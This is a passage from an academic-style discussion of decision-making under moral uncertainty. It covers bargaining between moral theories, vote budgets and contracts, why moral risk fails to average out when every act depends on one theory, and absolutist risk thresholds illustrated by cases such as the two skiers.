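If Jenny treats the two choices as one decision, she compares four plans. The worst score for each theory among the undominated plans is −10, so Greaves and Cotton-Barratt use that as the fallback. Each plan is then judged by the product of the two theories' gains over the fallback. Killing someone and funding the extinction-risk work gains 20 on one theory and nothing on the other, so the product is zero. Letting two die and supporting the homeless also has a product of zero. Killing someone and supporting the homeless gains 1 on each theory, for a product of 1. Letting two die and funding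 the extinction-risk work gains 19 on each, for a product of 361, and no lottery over the plans has a higher product. Jenny therefore chooses that plan, which scores (9, 9).

The coin tosses are therefore worse in expectation on both theories, by 9 points each. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt assume that every theory evaluates risky options by their expected scores, so (0, 0) is how the two theories score the pair of tosses. If Jenny makes both choices together, the utilitarian theory can concede 1 point on the killing and get 19 on the money, and the common-sense theory can do the reverse. If she decides about the killing alone, neither theory has anything to offer in return for a concession. Nash's axioms require a choice on the Pareto frontier, but the rule can only meet that requirement among the options included in the decision. The pair of tosses is off the frontier for the two choices together,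 although each toss is on the frontier for its own choice.

The result holds even if the credences are unequal. On the same numbers, the compromise remains the joint solution for any credence in the utilitarian theory from 0.05 to 0.95, while the coins for the separate choices become more biased. The result also holds if the worst-score fallback is replaced by a lottery between the theories' favourite plans. That lottery scores (0, 0), the compromise gains 9 on each theory, and the single choices still end in coin tosses. The result changes if the fallback is doing nothing, which lets the two people die. That is already the best outcome on the common-sense theory, so no bargain can move Jenny away from it, and she lets them die even when she considers that choice alone. But she would do the same if the killing were a small matter on the common-sense theory and a huge one on the other, so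 this fallback gives the intuitive answer by luck.

### The demand for small-world consistency

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt draw a general objection from this case. They argue that a rule is usable only if some small-world model approximates the rule's answer in the grandest model, and that no smaller model is privileged over the others. A rule should therefore give structurally the same solution across a wide variety of small models of the same situation, a condition they call small-world consistency. The Nash rule violates this condition, but MEC with a fixed scale satisfies it for separable choices.

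In their 2019 draft, they judged bargaining worse than MEC on this count and one other. The second was that the rule ranks splitting a budget equal to tossing a suitably weighted coin for all of it, provided each theory's expected score is the same, whereas people who want to split a budget usually don't think a coin toss would do as well. They tentatively ranked bargaining below at least one version of MEC in the draft, but in the version published in 2024, which Kaczmarek and colleagues quote, they found it neither obviously superior nor clearly inferior.

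Plant (2022), in *Wheeling and dealing*, doesn't regard the dependence on boundaries between decisions as an objection in principle. He argues that planning a life is complicated even for someone with no moral doubts, and nobody thinks people should therefore use simplistic rules. His example is a student with 40 per cent credence in a theory that puts extinction risk first and 60 per cent in one that puts poverty first. If she treated her career and her donations as separate decisions, she would split each 60 to 40, but dividing a career between two fields seldom works well. She might do better to decide both together, specialising in one field and giving considerably more of her money to the other cause.

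Plant is right that planning is hard for everyone, but the comparison understates the problem, because bargaining creates a need for joint planning even when neither theory does. A morally certain person loses nothing by making separable choices one at a time. Jenny loses by doing so, even though her choices are separable on both of her theories.

On the other side, small-world consistency treats the difference between Jenny's two answers as a defect without asking which answer is better. Here both theories agree that the joint answer is better, so one could equally conclude that a bargaining agent should use a wide boundary. This generalises. Take two theories that disagree on each of a series of separable two-way choices, with worst scores as the fallback, and let S₁ be the most the first theory could gain over the whole series. Deciding one at a time gives that theory an expected pS₁.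 Suppose the joint bargain gives it g₁. Mixing in a tiny chance ε of the first theory's favourite plan, on which the second theory gains nothing, would change the logarithm of the product by about

ε × [p(S₁ − g₁)/g₁ − (1 − p)]

This can't be positive, because the joint bargain is already the best available. So g₁ is at least pS₁, and the same argument works for the second theory. On either theory, then, deciding everything together is never worse in expectation than tossing a coin for each choice.

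The guarantee doesn't cover the steps in between. In this constructed example, the purchasing agent buys milk, eggs and chicken, with credence 0.5 in a cost theory and 0.5 in a welfare theory. The cheap versions gain 12, 10 and 10 points respectively on the cost theory, and the humane versions gain 2, 10 and 10 on the welfare theory.

| Boundary | What the agent does | Expected gains, cost and welfare |
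|---|---|---|
| Each purchase alone | Tosses a coin for each | 16 and 11 |
| {milk}, {eggs, chicken} | Tosses a coin for milk; buys one of the others cheap and one humane | 16 and 11 |
| {milk, eggs}, {chicken} | Buys cheap milk and humane eggs; tosses a coin for chicken | 17 and 15 |
| All three together | Buys cheap milk; gives eggs and chicken each a 20 per cent chance of being cheap | 16 and 16 |

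Grouping eggs with chicken achieves nothing, because the ratio of the two theories' stakes is the same for each, so no swap would benefit both theories. Grouping milk with eggs helps both theories. Adding chicken to that group then takes a point from the cost theory and gives one to the welfare theory. The last two results are both undominated, so a designer who prefers the last row needs some reason other than efficiency, such as the view that a theory's gains on milk should count against its claims on chicken.

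### A marketplace with property rights

Kaczmarek and colleagues derive their fallback from an analogy with markets. Their moral marketplace theory models each moral theory as an economic agent, its representative, who owns a share of the decision maker's resources equal to the decision maker's credence in the theory. A representative may spend its share on anything the decision maker could, and may sign a contract with another representative if both would do better by it. If they sign nothing, each spends its own share, so the proportional split is the fallback. Where a contract would help, the Nash product determines which one they sign. (The credences have already set the size of the shares, so the authors use the version of the product without exponents.)

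One of their cases shows how a contract can change the outcome completely. Jane is equally torn between total utilitarianism, which favours funding a fertility programme, and anti-natalism, on which creating people is gravely wrong and which favours funding contraception. Both theories see some good in malaria nets. If f, c and m are the fractions of her money that go to fertility, contraception and malaria, the scores are

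CW₁ = 10f − 10c + 3m

CW₂ = −10f + 10c + 3m

At the fallback, f and c are both 0.5, and both theories score 0 because the two programmes cancel out. The product of the gains is (3m)² − (10f − 10c)², which is highest when all the money goes to malaria. Each theory then scores 3. Neither representative would have made this choice alone, because a dollar for its own programme scores higher on its theory than a dollar for malaria, whatever the other representative does.

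When options can't be split, the representatives need a different kind of property to bargain with. Kaczmarek and colleagues suggest giving each theory's representative a lottery ticket whose chance of winning equals the credence in that theory, with the winner choosing the option. In their example, a flood threatens 10 giraffes in one mineshaft and 20 canaries in another. The decision maker has equal credence in Peter Singer's view that these animals have the same moral status and Shelly Kagan's view that canaries have less. An even lottery between the two rescues has an expected score of 15 on Singer's view and 7.5 on Kagan's. Blocking neither shaft saves some of both species and scores 16 and 8, so the representatives agree in advance to do that whoever wins. When representatives can't agree, the decision maker holds the lottery in one version of the theory and takes the option most likely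 to win it in the other. Kaczmarek and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether real lotteries are tolerable in matters of life and death. Under the first version, an agent that faces such choices repeatedly will hold many of them.

Like any other form of bargaining, a marketplace needs a rule for which choices are bargained over together. If Jenny's representatives meet separately about the killing and the money, they have nothing to trade at either meeting. In the lottery version, she then tosses a coin for each choice. In the other version, each choice is a tie, so all four combinations are permissible, including the one that scores −9 on both theories. Kaczmarek and colleagues think the compromise is the right answer. They reach it by proposing that Jenny's options are the plans she can decide on now, which here include all four combinations.

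Contracts can also cover future choices. Lloyd gives an example in *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, an earlier version of the marketplace idea. An agent with credence 0.5 in each of two theories has 100 units to spend now on goods D or E, and will have another 100 to spend later on E or F. The first theory's score is 10d + 2e + f and the second's is d + 2e + 10f, where d, e and f are the amounts bought. If each theory's representative spends its own half each time, the agent buys 50 of D, 100 of E and 50 of F, and both theories score 750. If the second representative gives the first its share now in exchange for the first's share later, the agent buys 100 of D and 100 of F, and both theories score 1,100.

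Lloyd argues that such contracts remove the dependence on how choices are divided up, because the representatives bargain over the agent's whole future. But the agent then has to know all the choices it will ever face, or at least assign probabilities to them, and Lloyd admits that any real-life application would have to include these probabilities. He responds that a standard of correct choice may be complicated as long as a simpler procedure approximates it. He leaves that procedure to future research, and small-world consistency was meant to ensure that one exists.

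### Vote budgets

A moral theory can have less influence over one choice and more over another without a contract covering the second. The economist Alessandra Casella devised a system like this, called storable votes, for committees that meet repeatedly. Each member receives a vote at every meeting and can cast it or save it, so a member who cares little about one decision can save that vote and cast several on a later decision that matters more to them.

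This example, constructed for illustration, shows how the system could work for Jenny. Each of her theories receives one vote per choice because her credences are equal, and she tosses a coin if there is a tie. In the first choice, about killing, 1 point is at stake on the utilitarian theory, so she saves that theory's vote. On the common-sense theory 19 points are at stake, so she casts that theory's vote. The common-sense theory wins by one vote to nil, and the two people die. In the donation choice, the utilitarian theory has two votes and the common-sense theory has one, so the money goes to extinction-risk work. Jenny arrives at (9, 9) without comparing the four plans.

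She needed only a rough idea of how much later choices tend to matter on each theory. If she had cast the utilitarian vote on the first choice, both choices would have been ties. Saving the vote loses utilitarianism half a point in expectation on the killing and gains it 9.5 on the donation, so saving is worthwhile if the chance of such a donation arising is more than about 5 per cent. An agent that knows its working week fairly well could make this estimate even if it couldn't list any of next week's orders.

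With vote budgets, part of the boundary problem becomes how often the agent issues votes. If the purchasing agent issues a vote for every item, each theory gets forty votes for a basket of forty items, and a theory with nothing at stake on the cleaning supplies can save nearly all of its votes for the eggs. If the agent issues one vote per basket, each theory has almost no votes to save within a day. A designer could issue votes by the hour or by the dollar, so that splitting an order doesn't create influence, but would still need to justify the unit. Human committee members decide for themselves how to spend their votes, and sometimes bluff, but the designer must write a strategy for each moral theory.

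### When an old bargain binds a changed agent

Saved votes and forward contracts both let past choices partly control present ones. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes on decision theory, found a case where this looks unreasonable. *Beyond Astronomical Waste* restates his puzzle, which concerns the value that would be lost if the universe's resources went unused. That loss is vast by everyday standards but small compared with what would be at stake in a universe with far more resources. A total utilitarian should therefore have been willing to trade influence in a universe like ours for influence in much larger ones. Perhaps someone with some credence in total utilitarianism should now act as if that trade had happened.

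Suppose an agent has credence 0.5 in total utilitarianism and 0.5 in a theory on which only people alive today matter. Without a trade, it gives each theory half of its budget. It thinks a small universe and a vast one are equally likely. On the utilitarian theory, a dollar does a million times as much good in the vast universe, while on the present-people theory it does the same good in both. The theories' representatives agree that the present-people theory will control the whole budget if the universe is small and 40 per cent of it if the universe is vast. That theory's expected share rises from 50 per cent to (100 + 40)/2 = 70 per cent. The utilitarian representative gives up 50 percentage points in the small universe for 10 in the vast one, where each is worth a million times as much, so both theories gain in expectation. Then the agent learns that the universe is small. It still has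 credence 0.5 in total utilitarianism, but the contract requires it to spend nothing on what that theory recommends.

Wei Dai accepts that a total utilitarian may reject the argument. The objection that no such deal ever took place helps only agents that have not yet started making deals. Making deals conditional on what the agent later discovers does not help either, because this deal is already conditional in that way.

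Lloyd replies that an agent should never be governed by what he calls "the dead hand of her past evidence". It should act on the contracts the representatives would have signed had they always known what the agent knows now. If they had always known the universe was small, they could not have made trades that depended on it being large, so the budget returns to an even split. Lloyd treats changes of moral belief the same way. If the agent has moved most of its credence from one theory to another, it should reconstruct the whole sequence of bargains as if it had always had its present credences, which shrinks the first theory's claims.

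This gives a sensible answer after the news arrives, but it makes for a worse plan overall. An agent known in advance to follow Lloyd's reply will divide its budget evenly whichever universe it turns out to inhabit. Before the news arrives, that plan is worse in expectation than the trade on both theories. The same problem faces the follower of My favourite theory in Gustafsson's case from the new argument, where each later choice looks reasonable but the choices together form a dominated plan.

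One of Lloyd's examples raises a further difficulty. An agent with credence 0.5 in each of two theories has 100 units to spend now on G or H, and a 20 per cent chance of another 100 to spend later on I or J. The first theory's score is 2g + h + i − 16j, and the second's is g + 2h − 6i + j, so buying J would be very bad according to the first theory. The representatives agree to spend all of the first 100 on H, which suits the second theory. In return, if the extra units arrive, the agent will buy 75.21 of I and only 24.79 of J. In effect, the second representative is selling insurance to the first. But when the extra units do arrive, Lloyd's reply replaces this contract with the one the representatives would have signed had they been certain the units would come, under which the agent buys 55.04 of I and 44.96 of J.

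Lloyd gives the expected scores in the first two rows below. The third row follows from his figures if the agent first acts on the contract and then revises it as he recommends.

| What the agent does | First theory | Second theory |
|---|---|---|
| No contract; each half spent separately | 0 | 100 |
| Contract signed and kept | 35.7 | 114.7 |
| Contract signed, then revised if the units arrive | −32.9 | 142.9 |

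The first theory makes its agreed concession in every case but receives less than it was promised in the one case the bargain was meant to protect it against, so it ends up worse off than if its representative had never bargained. This is because Lloyd has the representatives assume, at each stage, that contracts about later choices will be strictly enforced, but then has the agent revise the contracts when those choices arise. A representative that foresaw the revision would not have accepted those terms.

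Breaking such a contract wrongs nobody, since nothing is owed to a moral theory, and an agent that has come to think a theory false has little reason to keep honouring its claims. Lloyd's reply is therefore more persuasive when the agent's moral beliefs change than when it learns something about the size of the universe, which doesn't change its confidence in either theory. An agent with a vote budget faces the same choice. If its credence in a theory falls from 0.5 to 0.1 while that theory has twenty votes saved, the agent can honour all twenty and let a view it has mostly abandoned decide its next few choices, or it can cancel most of them and leave the theory with very little in return for its earlier concessions.

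## Repeated risks: why moral risk does not average out

In *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963), the economist Paul Samuelson describes offering his lunch companions a coin-toss bet that would win them $200 or lose them $100. One colleague refused because he would feel the loss more than the gain, but said he would take a hundred such bets. Over a hundred tosses, his expected gain would be $5,000, and he would lose money only if he won 33 tosses or fewer, which has a probability of about 0.04 per cent. If the colleague was reasonable, widening a decision boundary can make a cautious agent bolder.

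Samuelson thought the colleague was unreasonable, and proved a theorem to support this. Suppose the colleague maximises expected utility and would refuse the single bet at every level of wealth he could reach during the series. Once he has played 99 independent bets, the hundredth is just a single bet, so he would rather stop at 99 whatever he has won or lost. The same reasoning applies to the ninety-ninth bet, and so on back to the first. He therefore does best to refuse the whole series.

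The assumption about wealth is stronger than it looks. In expected utility theory, a person avoids risk only because each further dollar adds less utility than the one before. In *Risk Aversion and the Long Run* (2019), the philosopher Johanna Thoma calculates that someone who refuses the bet at every relevant level of wealth must value an extra dollar, once he is $2,000 richer, at no more than 0.2 per cent of a dollar he stands to lose today. Few people value money this way. Samuelson warned in a footnote that a long series might suit someone who would accept the single bet once he was richer. He also suspected that his colleague wanted to subdivide the risk, by making a hundred bets of $2 against $1, rather than take a hundred bets at the original stakes.

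Other theories of rational choice allow the colleague to have both preferences. Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility theory starts with the value of an option's worst outcome, then adds the gain from each outcome to the next better one, multiplied by r(p), where p is the probability of doing at least that well. If r(p) = p², a 50 per cent chance counts as only 25 per cent, and the single bet is worth −100 + 0.25 × 300 = −$25. An agent with this function refuses one bet but accepts any series of three or more.

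### A rescue centre and a fleet of cars

Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, finds the same pattern in choices designers make for machines. In one of her cases, an automated rescue centre can send a team to only one of two accidents. At the first, the team will certainly save one person. At the second, it has a 50 per cent chance of saving three people and otherwise saves nobody, for an average of 1.5 people saved. Thoma expects many people would still choose the first, and sees nothing irrational or immoral in that.

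Suppose a designer has to set one policy for a hundred independent cases of this kind. The safe policy saves exactly 100 people, and the risky one saves 150 on average. The risky policy does worse only if it succeeds 33 times or fewer. The probability of that is again about 0.04 per cent, well within Thoma's limit of 0.5 per cent. This matches the figure for Samuelson's bet because the rescue has the same structure, with the risky choice saving either two more people than the safe one or one fewer.

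In Thoma's other case, a self-driving car approaches a pedestrian who is stumbling at the roadside. If the car stays in its lane, it has a 0.3 per cent chance of killing the pedestrian. If it changes lanes, it has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing a crash that kills two people in another car. The expected number of deaths is 0.003 for staying and 0.002 for changing, but Thoma thinks many drivers would stay in their lane to rule out killing two people.

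Over 100,000 independent cases, staying in lane kills 300 people on average and changing lanes kills 200. Thoma compares both policies with a benchmark of 250 deaths. Staying in lane has about a 0.14 per cent chance of killing fewer than 250 people, slightly above the "<0.1%" she reports, but the difference doesn't affect her argument. Changing lanes has about a 0.7 per cent chance of killing more than 250, as she says. If the results of the two policies are independent, the chance that changing lanes kills more people than staying in lane is only about 0.01 per cent.

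Thoma concludes that an agent acting for those who control many similar choices should be risk-neutral in each one. Whether it should act for them or for its individual user is a separate question. The number of choices needed for the risk to average out depends on how much better the risky option is on average. Thoma considers a rescue in which the safe option saves one person for certain and the risky option has a 34 per cent chance of saving three, or 1.02 people on average. Over a hundred such rescues, the risky policy still does worse than the safe one about 46 per cent of the time. It would take roughly 27,000 rescues to bring that figure below 1 per cent.

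Even if an option has only a very small chance of doing worse, that doesn't settle whether to choose it. Samuelson pointed out that a rule of always picking the option more likely to leave one better off can lead to circular preferences. The rule would also favour taking a bet with a 51 per cent chance of winning a million dollars and a 49 per cent chance of losing a million. Zhao, in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, adds that a risk-averse person gives extra weight to bad outcomes, so telling her that they are unlikely may beg the question.

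Zhao relies instead on a result by Stephen Ross. If a series of independent gambles with positive expected values is long enough, and no gamble is much larger than the rest, an expected-utility maximiser will accept the series unless her utility falls exponentially or faster as her losses grow. Zhao argues that nearly everyone should therefore prefer a policy of maximising expected moral value over a lifetime of risky choices, and should follow that policy in each choice.

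A lifetime may be too short for repetition to make the risky option better, though. Wilkinson's *Can risk aversion survive the long run?* describes a donor who can either cure one person of blindness for certain or take a 1 in 100 chance of curing 101. If the donor's utility is the square root of the number cured, the risky option becomes better only after about 2,540 repetitions. Wilkinson also shows that some risk-averse agents never come to prefer the risky option, however long the series. Repetition also doesn't help when the two options have the same expected value, such as curing one person for certain or tossing a coin to cure either two people or none. And a decision with high enough stakes can outweigh everything else an agent will ever do. These exceptions leave plenty of room for caution, but a wide boundary makes caution harder to defend in ordinary cases with many independent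 risks.

### When every act depends on the same theory

All these results assume that the risks are independent. In this constructed case, an agent can perform an act up to a hundred times, and each time the act either adds 3 points to the total moral score or subtracts 2, with equal probability. The points are on one fixed scale, and the theories add them up, with no threshold beyond which further harm counts for more.

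In the empirical version, the agent knows which moral theory is true but not what each act will cause, and a separate coin toss decides whether each act goes well. If k of the hundred acts go well, the total is 3k − 2(100 − k) = 5k − 200. The total is negative only if k is 39 or less, which has a probability of about 1.8 per cent. One of Zhao's cases has the same proportions. A health official can either save 400 of 1,000 infected people for certain or take a 50 per cent chance of saving them all, so the gamble saves either 600 more people or 400 fewer. (Zhao puts the chance that the gamble does worse over a hundred repetitions at 2.8 per cent, but that figure includes ties.)

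In the moral version, the agent knows exactly what each act will cause but doesn't know how to judge it. It has credence 0.5 in a theory that gives each act 3 points and 0.5 in a theory that gives each act −2. If the first theory is true, it is true for all hundred acts, so the total is +300. If the second is true, the total is −200. The probability of a negative total is 50 per cent, the same as for a single act.

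The general formula for the spread shows why. Let σ be the standard deviation of one act's score, n the number of acts, and ρ the correlation between any two of them. The standard deviation of the total is then

σ × √(n × [1 + (n − 1) × ρ])

When the risks are independent, ρ is 0 and the spread grows only with the square root of n, while the expected total grows with n. When the risk in every act depends on the same theory, ρ is 1 and the spread grows as fast as the expected total. The table applies this to the constructed case, where σ is 2.5. The last column gives the risk-weighted value for an agent with r(p) = p².

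| Acts | Expected total | Standard deviation | Chance of a negative total | Risk-weighted value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One act | 0.5 | 2.5 | 50% | −0.75 |
| A hundred, independent risks | 50 | 25 | 1.8% | About 36 |
| A hundred, same theory throughout | 50 | 250 | 50% | −75 |

Zhao makes the same point in a footnote and concludes that the long-run argument can't be extended to moral uncertainty. If a single coin toss decided all hundred of Samuelson's bets, the colleague would win $20,000 or lose $10,000, and nobody who refused the single bet would accept those stakes. Samuelson's advice to subdivide the risk doesn't help either, because a hundred acts, each a hundredth of the size, would still add up to +3 or −2 depending on which theory is true.

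An agent with r(p) = p² refuses one morally risky act because its value is −0.75, and refuses a hundred taken together because their value is exactly a hundred times that. Widening the boundary of the decision to include all hundred acts would change its answer if the risks were independent, but doesn't when they are moral. Performing the acts one at a time doesn't let the agent learn either. Someone who keeps losing money on a bet can see the losses and stop, but an agent that has performed a morally doubtful act fifty times knows no more about whether it was right than it did at the start.

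A wide boundary gives some cautious agents more reason to be cautious about moral risk. Suppose an agent values its total score at its square root and already has 250 points on either theory from everything else it does. For a single act, the average of √253 and √248 is about 15.83, slightly above √250, which is about 15.81, so the agent performs the act. For all hundred acts together, the average of √550 and √50 is about 15.26, so it refuses them. If it could choose how many to perform, it would choose 42. If it judged each act as if it were the only one, it would perform all hundred, even though it would refuse them as a package. It would accept the package if the risks were independent.

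### Whether caution about moral risk is justified

MEC is neutral toward moral risk. In the constructed case, it assigns each act a value of 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 2 = 0.5 and all hundred a total of 50, whether the risks are independent or shared. An agent using MEC therefore performs all hundred acts in both cases, however its choices are divided into decisions, even though shared risk carries an even chance of a total of −200.

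A natural argument for maximising expected value is that it almost always does better in the long run, but MEC can't rely on this argument when one moral theory is true throughout. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord argue that moral uncertainty should be treated like factual uncertainty. Their argument doesn't depend on the long run, but it is weaker if one of the main reasons for maximising expected value under factual uncertainty doesn't apply to moral uncertainty.

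Chelsea Rosenthal, whom Zhao quotes, argues that some moral gambles are reckless. One act might be extremely good or horrific, another might be mildly good or mildly bad, and their expected scores could be nearly equal. She thinks taking the first gamble is sometimes reprehensible even though taking the second may be acceptable. A defender of MEC can reply that a horrific act already gets a very low score, so extra caution would count its badness twice. This reply works only if choiceworthiness already includes everything that matters about risk, which is part of their dispute.

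An agent that is unsure of both the facts and morality can also take an expectation in more than one way. It can score the whole gamble under each theory and then average those scores, or it can average the theories' scores for each final outcome and then take the expectation over outcomes. Only the first procedure can reflect a theory's own aversion to factual risk. Dietrich and Jabarian, in *Decision Under Normative Uncertainty*, show that different versions of expected value maximisation can recommend different decisions and have different attitudes to risk, and they identify the condition under which the versions agree. If a theory is averse to factual risk in this way, its score for a hundred independent gambles may be more than a hundred times its score for one, and then even MEC's answer can depend on where the boundary between decisions is drawn.

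### Risks that are only partly shared

Real moral uncertainty rarely comes down to a single unknown. Even an agent that knew the true theory could misjudge what it implies in a particular case, and some of those mistakes would be independent of one another. To see how much this independence helps, suppose that if the first theory is true, each of the hundred acts gains 3 points with probability 0.8 and loses 2 with probability 0.2. If the second theory is true, those probabilities are reversed. Each act, taken alone, is still an even gamble between +3 and −2.

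The expected total is now +200 if the first theory is true and −100 if the second is. The independent mistakes bring the two totals closer together, but the chance of a negative total is still about 50 per cent. But if the probabilities are 0.55 and 0.45, the expected totals are +75 and +25, and the chance of a negative total falls to about 7 per cent. Moral risk therefore averages out only to the extent that the doubt is about individual cases rather than the theory behind them.

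Mistakes in applying a theory may also be shared across decisions. An agent that thinks a rule against deception covers only outright lies will make that mistake in every message it writes. So a designer can't use the distinction between doubt about theories and doubt about cases to tell which risks are independent.

Factual risks can also be shared. Whether hens suffer in a certain kind of cage is a factual question, but the answer is the same for every carton from a farm that uses those cages. The car case is much less reassuring if the estimated crash risk may be wrong. Suppose the chance that changing lanes causes a fatal crash is either 0.05 or 0.15 per cent, with equal probability, and is the same for every car. The average is still 0.1 per cent, so the policy's expected total is still 200 deaths. But if the higher figure is correct, the expected total is 300, the same as for staying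 in lane. The chance that changing lanes kills more people than staying in lane rises from about 0.01 per cent to about 25 per cent.

Moral risks can be partly independent, however, if they concern different questions. An agent may be unsure how much hens matter, whether it may flatter a customer, and how much a client's privacy is worth. If its doubts about a hundred such questions were independent, and each question governed one act in the constructed case, the chance of a negative total would again be 1.8 per cent. Full independence is unlikely, because a moral theory that answers one question usually answers many others. An agent that became convinced of utilitarianism would change its mind about hens, flattery and privacy together. Grouping varied choices should therefore reduce moral risk more than grouping repetitions of the same choice, but probably by less than it would if the questions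 were independent.

### Trying to make a difference in every choice

Caution can also go wrong when an agent applies it to its own contribution rather than to the overall result. *On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2022) describes a donor, Mustafa, choosing between two health charities, each of which he thinks has a 50 per cent chance of doing no net good. He may want to split his money between them even though one is slightly better in expectation, because splitting could reduce the chance that he achieves nothing to 25 per cent. The paper calls this difference-making risk aversion. It differs from wanting to avoid a bad outcome for the world, since how well the world goes may depend very little on what Mustafa does.

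In the simplest example, a coin toss determines how good the world would be without the agent, and the agent then chooses between two options.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 |
| Option A | 20 | 10 |
| Option B | 10 | 20 + x |

Option B is better for the world for any positive x. Each option gives an even chance of a worse or a better result. The worse result is 10 under both, and the better one is slightly higher under B. But the agent's own contribution is 10 for certain under A, while under B it is either nothing or 20 + x. If the agent values its contribution at its square root, it chooses A whenever x is below 20. Greaves and colleagues argue that nobody who cared only about how well the world goes would choose A.

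One reply, *Better difference-making views*, suggests ignoring which side of the coin gives which result. An agent could rank each option's possible results from worst to best and compare the options in that order. Doing nothing gives 0 and 10, A gives 10 and 20, and B gives 10 and 20 + x. A's contribution is then 10 and 10, and B's is 10 and 10 + x, so the agent chooses B.

This change alone doesn't solve another problem that Greaves and colleagues raise. Two agents, Rio and Renzo, can each choose a safe project that saves two lives but does a small amount of harm, equivalent to x lives, or a risky project that saves either four lives or none. The risky projects are linked so that if both agents choose them, one saves four lives and the other saves none. If x is small enough, an agent who is cautious about its own contribution chooses the safe project. If both do so, the total is 4 − 2x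 lives, when choosing the risky projects would have saved 4 for certain. Greaves and colleagues observe that this can't happen within a group whose members are cautious about the difference they make together.

The same thing can happen when one agent makes two choices separately under moral uncertainty. In a constructed example, the purchasing agent has credence 0.5 in each of two theories and two orders to place. Monday's bold option scores 4 on the first theory and 0 on the second, and Thursday's scores the reverse. Each day also has a safe option that scores 1.5 on both theories. If the agent applies r(p) = p² to its moral uncertainty, each bold option alone is worth 0.25 × 4 = 1, so it chooses the safe option twice and scores 3 on both theories. Its caution has led it to a dominated plan, because choosing the bold option twice would have scored 4 on both.

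A wider boundary fixes this because the two moral risks cancel. For an agent that considers both orders together, the two bold options score 4 in total whichever theory is true. An agent using MEC chooses the bold options even when it considers each order separately, since each has an expected score of 2, against 1.5 for the safe option. But if Thursday's bold option favoured the same theory as Monday's, the pair would score 8 on one theory and 0 on the other. The pair's risk-weighted value would be 2, against 3 for the two safe options, so the cautious agent would choose the safe options with either boundary.

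## Prohibitions and thresholds across many small choices

Even a cautious agent that weighs risks will accept some chance of doing wrong if the gain is large enough. Absolutist moral theories, by contrast, forbid certain acts, such as killing an innocent person, whatever good would come of them. An agent that only suspects an act is of the forbidden kind needs a further rule, and the usual candidates set a limit on acceptable risk. Whether the agent stays within that limit can depend on how its choices are divided into decisions, because several risks can each fall below the limit while their total exceeds it.

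### Two skiers

*Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (Jackson and Smith, 2006) gives the example of a skier who is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. An agent can save them only by shooting the skier. The agent's moral theory requires killing a deliberate attacker in defence of others, but absolutely forbids killing someone who endangers others unknowingly. The agent can't be sure whether this skier is acting deliberately or unknowingly.

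Lee-Stronach (2018), in *Morality Under Risk*, sets out the three rules that Jackson and Smith considered. Forbidding any act with some chance of breaking the prohibition would rule out practically everything, while forbidding only acts that are certain to break it would rule out practically nothing. The remaining rule sets a threshold, for example that the agent may shoot only if it is at least 95 per cent sure that the skier is an attacker.

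Suppose there is also a second skier on another slope, who threatens ten other people. The agent is 96 per cent sure about each skier, and the two probabilities are independent. Each shot passes the test on its own. But the chance that both skiers are attackers is 0.96 × 0.96 = 0.9216, so the two shots together fail the test. The agent ought to shoot the first skier and ought to shoot the second, but ought not to shoot both.

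With greater certainty, the same problem arises after more shots. If the agent is 99 per cent sure about each skier, five shots together pass (0.951) but six fail (0.941). Lee-Stronach, in *Morality, Uncertainty*, shows that the problem also arises if the cut-off applies to the expected amount of wrongdoing or the spread of possible results instead of to probability, so long as the theory permits some risks and sets the cut-off without comparing the available options. An absolutist could avoid the problem by specifying one level at which to describe acts, but would have to justify that choice. Most replies to Jackson and Smith are in effect different proposals about which level to use.

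### Drawing the boundary around the victim

Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008), in *Deontology, Individualism, and Uncertainty: A Reply to Jackson and Smith*, argue that the threshold can be kept if the prohibition rests on what an individual is entitled to object to. Each skier can object only to the 4 per cent chance that he himself is innocent. Neither bears the combined risk of 7.84 per cent, so neither can object to it, and the agent may shoot both.

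Lee-Stronach replies that the puzzle still arises when several acts affect one person. In his example, a patient has three life-threatening conditions, and each needs a drug that might harm her. Suppose the limit is a 5 per cent chance of harm and each drug carries a 2 per cent chance. Each treatment is within the limit, but all three together carry a risk of 1 − 0.98³, or about 5.9 per cent, which exceeds it. The natural answer is to add up all the risks to one patient, since she bears them all. This gives a clear boundary, but it permits an agent to impose a 2 per cent risk on each of a thousand people while forbidding it to impose the same risk three times on one person. And if the duty is to avoid killing any innocent person, whoever that may be, the combined risk to the two skiers is relevant after all.

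Patrick Hawley's reply, which Lee-Stronach also discusses, uses a wider boundary. The agent rules out every combination of acts that exceeds the limit, then chooses the best remaining one, so it shoots one skier. Lee-Stronach objects with a case of thirty patients, each of whom must receive one of two drugs. For each patient, there is a 90 per cent chance that drug A will cure and drug B will harm, and a 10 per cent chance of the reverse. The chance that drug A suits all thirty is 0.9³⁰, or about 4 per cent, so giving it to everyone is about 96 per cent likely to harm someone. Hawley's rule would forbid this even if the limit were 95 per cent. Every other combination is even more likely to harm someone, so the rule leaves the doctor with no permissible option, even though drug A is each patient's best chance.

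### Judging each choice alone

In *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, Tarsney evaluates each choice separately. He first answers a different objection, that any threshold is arbitrary. In his example, a man has tickets to a big game but thinks he may have promised to help a friend paint her house that afternoon. The man's moral theory ranks keeping a promise above any morally neutral act, and breaking one below. If he made no promise, he would rather go to the game.

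If the chance that he promised is at least 0.5, painting is at least as likely as the game to reach any given level of choiceworthiness, and more likely to reach some levels. Decision theorists call this stochastic dominance, and it is a strong reason to paint. If the chance is 0.49, the argument fails, because he has a 0.51 chance of an enjoyable and innocent afternoon at the game and only a 0.49 chance of doing at least that well by painting. The same threshold applies to moral doubt, for example if he knows that he agreed to help while on strong painkillers but is unsure whether such promises bind. Tarsney concedes that 0.5 seems far too lenient for a judge who may be about to punish an innocent person, and he leaves room for stricter rules.

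This threshold has the same problem with pairs. If each skier has a 0.3 chance of being innocent, the chance of killing an innocent person is below 0.5 for each shot, but the chance that at least one skier is innocent is 0.51. Tarsney responds with a principle he calls Minimalism, which says that the agent evaluates each simple choice by its own prospects and that a set of choices has no separate prospects to evaluate. Shooting both skiers is then permissible because each shot is. He argues that this fits how prohibitions work, since someone bound by a rule against lying may not lie now even to avoid telling five equally wrong lies later.

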